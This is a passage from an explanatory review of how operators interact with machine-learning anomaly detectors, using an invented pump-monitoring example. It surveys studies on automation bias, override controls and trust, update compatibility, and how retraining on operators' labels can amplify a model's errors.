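But the average error fell with AI, from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. Both results can be true because a change in the estimate affects the verdict only if it crosses the threshold. A pathologist who moves from 80% to 70% when the true value is 60% halves the error without changing the verdict. If the true value is 27% and the pathologist moves from 30% to 24%, the error is still three points, but the verdict is now wrong. Operators who adjust the severity of a pump fault could face the same problem if a threshold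 decides whether a crew goes out.

The 38 harmful changes make up 7% of the 560 assessments. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong, since the 560 include cases where its advice was correct. But people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, so some of the changes might have happened without any advice.

Time pressure made harmful changes larger but not more frequent. There were 19 in each condition. The final estimates were 27.8 points from the truth on average with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Participants also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. More experienced staff relied on it less.

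Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors.

| Error in the suggestion | People who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
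| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Most participants (79%) rejected one correct figure, which looked wrong to anyone who did not know the technical difference between two ways of measuring emissions. Trained plant operators would presumably do better in their own field, but the same contrast is likely on a dashboard. A frozen sensor shows up as a flat line, whereas recognising an unusual but harmless operating mode takes knowledge of the machine.

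Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, and was no less accurate overall. If a pump dashboard made rejecting a flag harder than confirming it, operators would probably accept more false alarms but dismiss fewer real faults. That could be worthwhile where an inspection costs much less than a failure. Making operators do extra work to add a missed fault would not have this benefit.

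### Hiding unreliable predictions

If wrong predictions mislead people, software could hide the ones it rates as unreliable. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this idea with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and decided whether to treat each one.

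Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to one of two groups. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the unreliable predictions, about 89% of which were wrong. Clinicians in this second group had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message was not an opinion about the patient.

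| Decisions affected by unreliable predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more than when they worked without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, despite the explanation. The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other diagnoses.

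In an exploratory comparison, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their work, and by two points among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference. Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness could have caused some of the later mistakes.

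The finding matters for monitoring because most stretches of data have no flag. If clinicians undertreat when the model explicitly declines to judge, pump operators may well take an empty space on the dashboard to mean the pump is healthy. A plant that hides uncertain detections to reduce automation bias should check whether its operators then miss more faults. In practice, the choice of what to hide would also be less accurate than in the study, where the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold.

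### When the experts disagree about the truth

All of these figures depend on someone deciding what the right answer was. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested how much that decision matters by scoring the same human judgements against two sets of answers.

The participants were 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training. Each student examined 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with an AI's help and once without, at least four weeks apart. In the sessions with AI, students recorded their own judgement first, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The X-rays came from a public repository, and the researchers chose them so that the AI's predictions would match the repository's labels for 35 of the 50.

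Doctors grade this disease from 0 to 4. In the repository, 25 of the knees were labelled grade 0 and counted as healthy, and 25 were labelled grades 2 to 4 and counted as diseased. One radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images again without seeing those labels, and settled disagreements at a meeting. They gave 23 of the 50 images grade 1, which means the signs of disease are doubtful. They judged only six knees clearly healthy and 21 clearly diseased.

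| | Repository labels (50 images) | Panel's grades (27 clear images) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Statistically significant gain in the main analysis | Yes | No |
| Right when accepting the AI's answer | 77% | 89% |
| Right when overriding it | 43% | 56% |

The students' overrides were usually wrong when judged against the repository's labels, but usually right when judged against the panel's grades. The two columns cover different sets of images, so changed labels are not the only reason for the difference.

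The measured benefit of the AI also depended on how the doubtful images were labelled. By the repository's labels, the AI raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on the 23 doubtful images and by only 2.5 points on the other 27. The researchers had trained it on other images from the same source, with the same kind of labels, so on doubtful knees it steered students towards the repository's answers, which counted as an improvement. When Baltay and colleagues counted all the doubtful knees as healthy, or all of them as diseased, the gain was not significant in either case.

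The AI may still have helped a little, because two secondary tests on the 27 clear images found a significant gain. After seeing the AI's answer, students corrected 61 mistakes on these images and changed 40 correct answers to wrong ones. However, the scores of 78.4% and 80.8% are only slightly above the 77.8% that anyone would have scored by calling all 27 knees diseased.

Changing the labels also changed which individual decisions counted as correct. The panel found disease in five knees that were labelled healthy in the repository. The AI had predicted disease in three of them, so 101 decisions to agree with it changed from wrong to right. It had predicted that the other two were healthy, so 51 decisions to agree with it changed from right to wrong. The personality trait most closely linked to accuracy also differed between the two sets of labels.

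The panel's grades may be wrong too. Before their meeting, the three readers had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of the agreement scale for several raters) of only 0.18 across the five grades and 0.38 on healthy versus diseased. They also gave more severe grades than the repository on average, which may only mean they were stricter. Baltay and colleagues conclude that the results changed between two expert standards, but do not claim to know which was closer to the truth.

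Reviewers can judge alarms from some signals with much more certainty. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored the full heart, pressure and oxygen recordings of 461 intensive-care patients. Nurse scientists used a set procedure to review 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms, with a reported reliability of 95% between reviewers. Pump faults probably fall between the two cases, since an inspection can show whether a bearing is broken but can't always settle whether slight wear should count as a fault.

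A plant can measure its own operators in a similar way if it inspects a random sample of the pumps whose flags they rejected and counts the doubtful cases separately. Suppose technicians follow up 50 of Team B's 530 rejections and find three faulty pumps, 44 healthy ones and three with wear that they can't agree about. In that sample, the team's overrides were right between 88% and 94% of the time, depending on how the plant treats the three doubtful pumps. Applied to all 530 rejections that month, those rates imply between about 32 and 64 dismissed faults, and the small sample adds further uncertainty.

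## Does the power to override make operators trust the system more?

People are more willing to use a model when they can change its output, but experiments have had mixed results on whether they also trust it more. Correcting a model's mistakes sometimes lowers people's opinion of it.

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire, for example by rating their agreement that a system performs reliably. Perceived accuracy is their estimate of how often the system is right. Willingness to use it, or reliance, is what they do with its output. An operator in the invented pump room might say he distrusts the monitor, correctly estimate that only 14% of its flags are real faults, and still check every flag because a failed pump costs far more than an inspection.

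### Choosing a model that people can adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus. Most people had to choose between their own predictions and those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

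When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use the model. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied the amount of control and found that people chose the model about as often with a little control as with a lot. Of those who could not adjust the model, 47% chose it, compared with 71% of those who could move its predictions by 10 or by 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could move them by only 2.

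Use of the model rose sharply in both studies, but Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences in people's confidence in it. In a supplementary study, letting people adjust another person's predictions also raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%. People may simply like having a say over any advice they know is imperfect.

The third study does suggest that people think better of a model when they can adjust it. Its 818 participants first made ten predictions by a method the researchers assigned, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model rated it more highly relative to themselves, and 30% of them chose to use it without adjustment, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use its predictions unchanged. However, those required to use the model's predictions had made none of their own in the first round, so they had not yet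 seen how badly they would do.

These results apply only partly to a dashboard. A pump operator can't decide whether the plant has a monitor, only how much attention to pay to it. Rejecting a flag also reverses the model's classification, whereas the adjustments in these studies were often slight. Changing a fault from urgent to routine is closer to those adjustments.

### Correcting a face detector

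*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that correcting a system can lower trust. The researchers showed 153 online workers 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30, with boxes that an AI had supposedly drawn around human faces. The researchers had placed the boxes by hand and planted errors in 18 photographs.

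One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each result as correct or incorrect, and expected its answers to go to the researchers. The system did not learn from either group. Instead, the researchers made its accuracy rise from 70% to 90%, fall from 90% to 70%, or stay at 80%.

The people who corrected boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. Both effects were small. Generalised eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers explained by the difference between the groups, was 0.049 for trust and 0.035 for perceived accuracy. Participants noticed whether the system got better or worse, but this had no detectable effect on their trust.

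Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes better when they have to fix them, because fixing takes more effort than accepting a correct result. But the two groups also differed in whether they believed the system was learning, so this experiment could not show which difference mattered.

### Faces, words and matters of opinion

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three further experiments. The first varied participants' correction work separately from their belief that the system was learning. The other two used textbook passages instead of photographs. A classifier labelled each passage as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave the classifier no feedback, some corrected the topic, and some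 also chose better words. All the systems were right 80% of the time in every round, and none of them learned.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 university students |
| Material | Photographs | Passages in a fixed order | Passages in varied orders |
| Effect of feedback on stated trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
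| Effect of feedback on estimated accuracy | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Estimated accuracy over the three rounds | Fell (0.022) | Rose (0.166) | Rose (0.045) |

Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that giving feedback lowers trust and perceived accuracy when answers are objectively right or wrong, as with faces, but not when they are partly a matter of opinion, as with the most relevant words. The first half of this conclusion goes beyond the results of Experiment 1. People who corrected boxes did not differ significantly from the others in stated trust or estimated accuracy, although the difference in estimated accuracy was close to significant. The only significant difference was that they were more inclined to think the system had got worse (effect size 0.037).

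The 2020 experiment found the reverse, with effects on trust and estimated accuracy but none on perceived change. Experiment 1 is not an independent check on that result, because two of its four groups reuse the 2020 data. Its clearest finding is that believing the system was learning made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

It is also unclear from the experiments whether opinion explains the contrast. The text classifier highlighted words to explain its verdicts, while the face detector gave no reasons. And people who corrected only a passage's topic, which has a right answer, trusted the classifier no less than those who gave no feedback.

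Honeycutt and colleagues also say that people came to "distrust" the face detector and to "mistrust" the text classifier. They don't define either word, and elsewhere they use both for too little trust. Here, "distrust" seems to mean underrating a system and "mistrust" overrating it, since participants' estimates of accuracy fell for the detector and rose for the classifier while the actual accuracy of both stayed at 80%. The estimates changed this way whatever kind of feedback participants gave. Participants answered the trust questionnaire only at the end, so the experiments show that perceived accuracy changed over time, but not whether trust did.

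Anomaly monitoring has something in common with both tasks. Rejecting false alarms is closest to correcting face detections. Whether a bearing is worn is a matter of fact, and a false alarm from a loose sensor can look as plainly wrong as a box around a tree. The pump operators reject about 17 false alarms a day if they judge every flag correctly. Judging how severe a fault is, or whether odd but harmless behaviour deserves a flag, is more like choosing the most relevant words.

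But an operator often can't see the right answer immediately, as someone looking at a photograph can. If the pattern in these experiments holds, operators will underrate a monitor whose mistakes are obvious and overrate one whose mistakes are hard to recognise. Overrating is probably more dangerous, because nothing on the screen would contradict it.

### Weak models, strong models and explanations

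Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied feedback, explanations and model quality. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a model had classified as about hockey or baseball. Some could not give feedback, some corrected or confirmed each label, and some listed the three words they thought most useful for the decision. Half of the participants saw the three words that had most influenced the model. Those who gave feedback expected the model to use it only after the twentieth email.

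In the first experiment, with 178 participants, the model was about 75% accurate. Both kinds of feedback increased stated trust and reduced frustration, but people who gave feedback by listing words also rated the model as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. Explanations reduced trust and increased frustration, apparently because the highlighted words showed how poor the model's reasons were.

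The second experiment had 180 participants and a model that was about 95% accurate. Feedback no longer increased trust overall. People who had to list words without seeing the model's own words trusted it less than those who had neither feedback nor explanations. Being asked for detailed help may have made them think a good model was flawed, though the experiment did not test this.

The pump monitor resembles the strong model across all windows, but operators mainly see its flags, where it resembles the weak model, so they will probably experience it as weak. On this evidence, a reject button would make such a monitor less frustrating, while explanations could lower trust by exposing bad reasoning. Lower trust would be useful if the reasoning is in fact bad.

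### Why the experiments disagree

One likely reason is that the forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies could adjust a prediction or leave it alone, whereas the people reviewing photographs for Honeycutt and colleagues had to correct every mistake. In the first two studies, the forecasters also chose their method before seeing any results, while each mistake the reviewers corrected was obvious. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that optional feedback, which is more common in practice, might have a different effect.

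The gap between use and trust also explains some of the conflict. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback about an AI's performance can fail: people's stated belief may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting how much they rely on the AI. Conversely, the forecasting studies suggest that reliance can rise while stated confidence stays much the same.

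But trust and use are related. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), AI assistants that adapted their behaviour to users' current trust reduced under-reliance when trust was low and over-reliance when it was high. Adapting to trust would hardly have helped if trust were unrelated to reliance. A plant should therefore treat falling trust as a warning, but check the log to see whether operators have begun to ignore flags.

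The idea that correcting draws attention to errors fits the 2020 face experiment and the lower accuracy ratings from people who listed words for the email model, but it doesn't explain why feedback increased trust in the weak email model. Effort may account for part of the difference, since confirming or correcting a label takes one click and redrawing boxes takes longer. But listing three words also takes effort, and it increased trust. None of these experiments measured which mistakes people remembered, so the attention explanation remains a plausible guess.

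For the pump dashboard, the safest choice seems to be to keep the reject button quick and make longer corrections optional. An operator who has to redraw the start and end of 17 false alarms a day could easily come to trust the monitor less than its record justifies.

### Expecting the system to learn

Many people assume that a model learns from its mistakes by itself. Smith-Renner and colleagues showed participants an email that the weak model had misclassified and asked how it would classify the same email now. Of those who had given feedback, 82% expected it to be right, as did 53% of those who had given none, even though their model had received nothing to learn from. One participant said that such programs get better the more they run.

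The people who gave feedback had some reason to be optimistic. When the researchers later added each person's feedback to the weak model, its average accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.6% with corrected labels and to 86.2% with suggested words. But the improved model could still misclassify individual emails.

This expectation could cause problems on a dashboard. Suppose an operator rejects a flag on Monday because of a loose sensor, and the same flag returns on Tuesday. The engineers may retrain the model only once a month, and they may rightly exclude the data from the loose sensor. But the operator may conclude that nobody uses the corrections and stop making them carefully. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a decision-maker less after giving their views and seeing them ignored.

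Believing the system was learning had no such effect in Experiment 1, but participants spent only about 11 minutes on the task and agreed only mildly that the system used their feedback correctly (an average of 4.71 on a scale of 1 to 7). Disappointment may take longer to develop. A message beside the button could prevent some of it by stating that a rejection closes the alarm now and that engineers will review the label before the next retraining.

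People may also assume that an update must have helped because they contributed to it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) with a simple game in which a software agent collected coloured balls and avoided lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software then replaced it with whichever ready-made agent agreed most with the corrections so far. The replacement could be better or worse than the old agent, and the participants who saw demonstrations knew this.

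One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new agents side by side, either on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. The last method made people significantly better at telling whether the update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse. It also made them less likely to assume that feedback always helps.

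A plant could use this idea by showing operators the past windows on which the old and new versions of the pump monitor disagree most. The researchers could calculate each agent's score exactly, but a plant knows which version was right only if someone has inspected the pump, so it would have to choose the windows differently. Without inspection results, operators would see what had changed but not whether the change was an improvement.

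### When a more accurate model makes the team less accurate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make a model more accurate but lower the joint performance of the model and its user. Users learn from experience when they can rely on the model, and the update may introduce errors in those cases. Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits with users' earlier experience.

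Suppose 60 of the pumps' 100 monthly faults are bearing faults and 40 are seal leaks. The operators have learned that version 3.2 of the monitor rarely misses a bearing fault but often misses a leak. So they rely on it for the bearings and check the seals on their rounds, finding every leak it misses. The engineers then install version 3.3.

| | Version 3.2 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing faults flagged, out of 60 | 57 | 48 |
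| Seal leaks flagged, out of 40 | 23 | 38 |
| All faults flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 86 |
| Faults found by monitor and operators together | 97 | 88 |

The new version flags six more faults, but the plant as a whole finds nine fewer, because the operators still spend their time on the seals out of habit even though the pattern of errors has changed. If they knew about the change and could check bearings as thoroughly as seals, they could switch to bearings and find 98 faults.

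Bansal and colleagues found that current training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed retraining with a penalty for new errors, meaning cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the pump example, the penalty would make retraining less likely to improve detection of leaks while worsening detection of bearing faults. Engineers can set the size of the penalty, but preserving the old version's correct answers may lower overall accuracy.

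Operators may not notice such a change without help. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) studied model updates that also changed the model's explanations. The changed explanations did not affect how readily people adopted the model's recommendations, but they could alter people's stated trust and satisfaction. An operator might therefore feel less comfortable with version 3.3 but still rely on it for bearings as before. A release note that reports recall separately for bearings and seals would be more useful than one that reports a rise from 80% to 86%.

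### How little comes from working operators

The main experiments on adjustment and feedback used online workers, students and other volunteers, who sorted emails, checked photographs or predicted test results. None took place in a control room. Most sessions lasted less than half an hour, and a mistake cost participants a small bonus at most. A pump operator uses the same monitor for years, remembers when it missed a failure, and may have to answer for an override. Dietvorst and colleagues wrote that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

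Workplace incidents show that distrust can matter, but not whether a reject button causes or reduces it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators disabled alarms they distrusted, and accidents then increased significantly. Distrust of the software also contributed to the Michigan pipeline spill.

A plant with several control rooms could get better evidence by introducing a new correction tool in half of them, chosen at random. Every month, operators in all the rooms could rate their trust in the monitor and estimate the share of its flags that are real faults, while the log recorded how many flags they investigated. Inspection results would then show whether any change in trust had brought the operators' estimates closer to the monitor's real accuracy.

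## How can corrections make the next model worse?

Retraining on operators' verdicts can pass three kinds of mistake on to the next model. Even careful operators will confirm some false alarms as real, reject some real anomalies as normal, and never see some of the anomalies that the model missed.

### A month of labels from the pump room

Suppose an operator reviews the invented pump monitor's 580 flags, rejecting 450 of the 500 false alarms and wrongly rejecting 8 of the 80 real faults, so 98% of the overrides are right. Another operator accepts all 580 flags. In both cases, nobody reviews the 9,520 unflagged windows, so they enter the training data as normal.

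| | Careful operator | Operator who accepts every flag |
|---|---|---|
| Windows stored as faults | 122 | 580 |
| Normal windows among them | 50 | 500 |
| Real faults stored as normal | 28 | 20 |
| Model's precision, judged by these labels | 21% | 100% |
| Model's recall, judged by these labels | 100% | 100% |

The careful operator's month has only 78 wrong labels among 10,100 windows, less than 1%. But faults are so rare that 41% of the windows labelled as faults are really normal, and 28 of the 100 real faults are labelled normal. The number of wrong labels is a poor guide to the quality of the training data. An operator who rejected every flag would leave only 100 wrong labels, but the next model would have no examples of faults to learn from.

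The last two rows show why the damage is hard to see. Recall looks perfect because the only faults on record are those the model flagged. If the operator accepts everything, precision also looks perfect because the labels copy the model's output, but the real precision is still 14%.

### False alarms stored as faults

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, describe how a model's errors can corrupt later labels and grow stronger with each retraining. Eventually the model predicts its own past outputs instead of the outcome that people care about. The paper uses a simple rule for how labels go wrong:

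- a truly positive case always gets a positive label;
- a negative case that the model flagged gets a positive label with probability p;
- every other negative case gets a negative label.

For the pumps, p is the share of false alarms that the operator accepts, which is 0.1 for the careful operator and 1 for the one who accepts everything. The rule leaves out real faults that the operator rejects or the model misses. Adam and colleagues say that symmetric results hold if missed cases corrupt the labels instead.

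One way these labels cause harm is through the alarm threshold. Suppose the engineers reset the threshold after each retraining so that the monitor flags 5% of the windows labelled normal. If an operator has accepted every alarm, the 500 normal windows that looked most like faults are now labelled as faults. To flag 5% of the roughly 9,500 windows still labelled normal, the engineers have to lower the threshold until it catches about 475 more. The next month therefore brings about 975 false alarms, although the engineers' check still shows a false positive rate of 5%.

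If r is the target rate and f(t) is the real false positive rate in month t, then

f(t + 1) = r + (1 − r) · p · f(t).

This is a simplified calculation. It assumes that retraining does not change the ranking of the windows, that each month resembles the last, that the engineers use only the latest month's labels, and that operators accept false alarms at random. It also ignores the few real faults labelled normal. Starting from 500 false alarms in the first month, it gives:

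| Share of false alarms accepted (p) | False alarms in month 2 | False alarms in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 548 | 552 |
| 50% | 738 | 952 |
| 90% | 928 | 2,922 |
| 100% | 975 | 4,596 |

If operators accept a share p of the false alarms, and p is below 1, the rate settles at r / (1 − p(1 − r)). With r at 5%, that is 5.5% if they accept a tenth of the false alarms and 9.5% if they accept half. The rate keeps climbing towards 100% only when p is 1. On these assumptions, even a moderately sceptical operator limits how far the feedback loop raises the rate.

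Some organisations have no such operator. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) studied online applications to open accounts at a large bank. About 1% were fraudulent and the target false positive rate was 5%, figures similar to those for the pump monitor. When the software flags an application, the bank blocks it, so nobody learns whether it was honest. Banks commonly record such cases as fraud and train the next model on them, which makes p equal to 1.

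The researchers simulated this practice on more than 500,000 real applications, adding a month of data at each of four rounds. The model's false positive rate stayed at 5% when measured against the stored labels, but against the real labels, the rate for older applicants rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. Setting a separate threshold for each age group did not solve the problem, because those thresholds relied on the same wrong labels.

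*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes the same difficulty in online shopping, where blocking a suspected fraud prevents the shop from learning whether it was one. A plant can find out more easily, because a crew can open a flagged pump and inspect the bearing. If every false alarm in a pump room is stored as a fault, it is because nobody recorded what the crew found.

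### Simulations in intensive care

The most detailed experiments on this loop concern a model that predicts deaths in hospital. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. In the simulation, a doctor who trusts a false prediction of death gives the patient palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction has then come true, so no later check can correct the label. A wrongly confirmed pump fault is less serious, because the pump is still healthy and an inspection can show that.

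The researchers set the initial false positive rate at 20% and reset the threshold after every update to keep it there, as measured on the available labels. With logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum of measurements, the real false positive rate kept rising over about 50 updates. The model's AUC (another name for AUROC) stayed flat because it depends only on the order of the scores, which the updates left much the same even as they moved more surviving patients above the threshold. A hospital that tracked only AUC would therefore have missed the rise in false positives.

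AUC did fall for the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. When the labels were clean, a forest updated every year did much better than one trained on the 1996–1997 data and never updated. But when doctors followed every prediction, the never-updated forest did better. The hospital in this simulation has no good choice, because a model that is never updated goes out of date and an updated one learns to repeat its predecessor's mistakes.

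Updating the model on recent data alone did the most harm. The false positive rate rose fastest when the researchers adjusted the model slightly after each new batch, using only that batch. Refitting the model on the past year's data was also among the worst methods, even though earlier research had found it the best way to adapt when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. Keeping all the data, including the original training set, slowed the rise because the older, correct labels diluted the wrong ones.

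The 2022 paper found that frequent small updates did more harm than a few large ones if the engineers discarded old data as they went, but that frequency made no significant difference if they kept everything. In Pombal and colleagues' bank data, however, dropping older applications seemed to narrow the gap between the believed and real false positive rates, though it widened the difference between age groups. Keeping old data is probably a sensible default for a pump monitor, but it will not suit every dataset.

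The simulated clinicians' trust in the model strongly affected the rise in false positives. The researchers varied the share of predictions that the clinicians followed from 50% to 100%, and false positives rose more slowly when that share was lower. The clinicians' own false positive rate had much less effect than the model's.

In a more realistic version, trust was set to one minus the model's latest false positive rate, so that it would fall as the model got worse. This slowed the deterioration of the XGBoost model but not of the random forest. The forest's threshold rose quickly as the researchers tried to hold its false positive rate at 20%. The higher threshold made the forest look better on the original clean data, which the simulated clinicians used to judge it, so they kept trusting it. Pump operators could make the same mistake if they judged each new version of the monitor by its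 results on an old test set.

Correcting false alarms also protected a model better than raising its threshold to avoid about the same number of them. In the 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues compared two neural networks. One had a false positive rate of 20%, and simulated users corrected half of its false alarms. The other had a higher threshold and a rate of 10%, and nobody corrected its false alarms. Both began with about the same number of wrong labels, but the corrected network deteriorated considerably less. Raising the threshold removes only borderline false alarms and leaves the highest-scoring ones, whereas random corrections remove some of each. Real operators would probably overlook the most convincing false alarms, so their corrections might help less than the simulated ones did.

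Model size also mattered. At a false positive rate of 20%, large networks lost much more AUC than logistic regression did, because they can fit wrong labels more closely. At 10%, size had no clear effect. With clean labels and enough data, the largest network was better than logistic regression.

Adam and colleagues describe both studies as worst-case analyses, and the figures are consistent with that. If 10% of patients die, the model wrongly flags 20% of the rest, and doctors act on every false flag, the unit's death rate rises from 10% to 28% after the first deployment, which any hospital would notice. Pump room staff who accepted every flag would also notice the problem, provided that crews inspected the 500 healthy pumps and somebody counted the results. The simulations are most relevant to plants where operators confirm flags and nobody follows them up.

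### Real faults stored as normal

The careful pump operator also rejected eight real faults. The harm depends on which faults they were. If they resemble the 72 that the operator confirmed, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones and the next model may hardly change. But if all eight are seal leaks, and the operator confirmed few other leaks, the next model may classify leaks as normal. Errors that come from a consistent misunderstanding can therefore do more damage than the same number of random errors.

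In the worst case, each new version of the monitor misses every kind of fault that the operator rejected, and the operator then rejects a tenth of the faults it still flags. The number of faults flagged each month falls from 80 to 72 in the second month, 65 in the third and 25 in the twelfth. Measured recall stays at 100%, because nobody has recorded a fault that the monitor did not flag. Operators would have no reason to complain either, because they would just see fewer alerts, whereas a growing number of false alarms is hard to ignore.

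Acting correctly on a warning can mislabel training data, just as wrongly rejecting one can. Suppose a plant labels a window of sensor data as faulty only if the pump breaks down within the following month. The monitor flags a worn bearing, the crew replaces it, and the pump keeps running. The window then goes into the training data as normal, although the warning was right.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) call this a label inversion in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. They simulated it with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In the main test, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care, with a threshold set to catch 90% of deaths. The researchers divided the data into ten periods, retrained the model after each, and varied the effective intervention rate, which is the share of correct warnings that lead staff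 to prevent the death.

At the lowest rate they tried, 5%, a single retraining gave these results:

| | No effect on care | 5% of correct warnings prevent a death |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| False positive rate | 56% | 73% |

Models that had more effect on care degraded more, but not in proportion. Averaged over all the retrainings, the false positive rate was 40% when the model had no effect on care, 52% at an intervention rate of 5%, and 59% at 50%. In University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, the research team warns that a carelessly deployed model can "eventually render itself useless". That warning goes further than these results, in which performance fell after the first one or two retrainings and then roughly levelled off.

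Prevented deaths may not explain the whole fall. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe, to represent neglect by doctors who relied on it. These patients look healthy in the data, so still catching 90% of deaths requires a lower threshold, which produces many more false alarms.

Using one model can also make a different model worse. In a second test, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and the researchers then built a new model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in its training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented an injury, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its false positive rate rose from 37% to 46%. A plant could have a similar problem if its vibration monitor prevented breakdowns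 and another team then trained a spare-parts planning model on the breakdown records.

Hospitals had warning systems before machine learning. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to argue that these systems have already shaped the records researchers use to train and judge new models. A plant's maintenance history likewise reflects its old fixed-limit alarms, so even its first model may be trained on altered labels.

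Most pump detections are less prone to label inversion than predictions of death are. Vaid and colleagues consider diagnostic models immune to it, because treatment can't change what was already wrong with the patient. A crew can check a diagnosis such as "this bearing is worn" by looking at the bearing they removed, but after a repair nobody can know whether a prediction such as "this pump will fail within a month" would have come true. The problem therefore mainly affects plants that use breakdowns as labels.

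Such a plant could also misread its own performance figures. If a pump monitor's warnings prevented every breakdown, its precision, judged by breakdowns, would be zero, because every warning would count as a false alarm. In a simulation reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, doctors acted on a model's warnings and prevented some of the outcomes it had predicted. The measured AUROC fell, although the model was as good as before. A hospital might respond by retraining the working model on the altered labels, which would start the loop. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a drop in measured performance can mean a model is helping, and that a harmful model may keep its accuracy.

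### Faults that nobody reviews

The careful operator's record stores 28 faults as normal, and the pump monitor missed 20 of them. More careful reviewing could not have caught these 20, because operators see only flagged windows, a problem known as selective labelling. The 9,520 unflagged windows keep the labels the model gave them, so 94% of the month's labels come from the model.

Card fraud teams work similarly. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe how investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and label their recent payments as genuine or fraudulent. Any other payment counts as genuine unless the cardholder disputes it within a certain time. The researchers tested several ways of using these labels on more than 75 million real online payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards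 a day.

A model trained only on the investigators' verdicts produced more precise alerts than one trained on the older, delayed labels or on both kinds pooled. But it had by far the worst AUC over all payments, because its training data consisted largely of suspicious payments. It could separate real fraud from payments that only look fraudulent, but it ranked other payments poorly. Averaging its scores with those of a model trained on the delayed labels gave more precise alerts than pooling the labels did.

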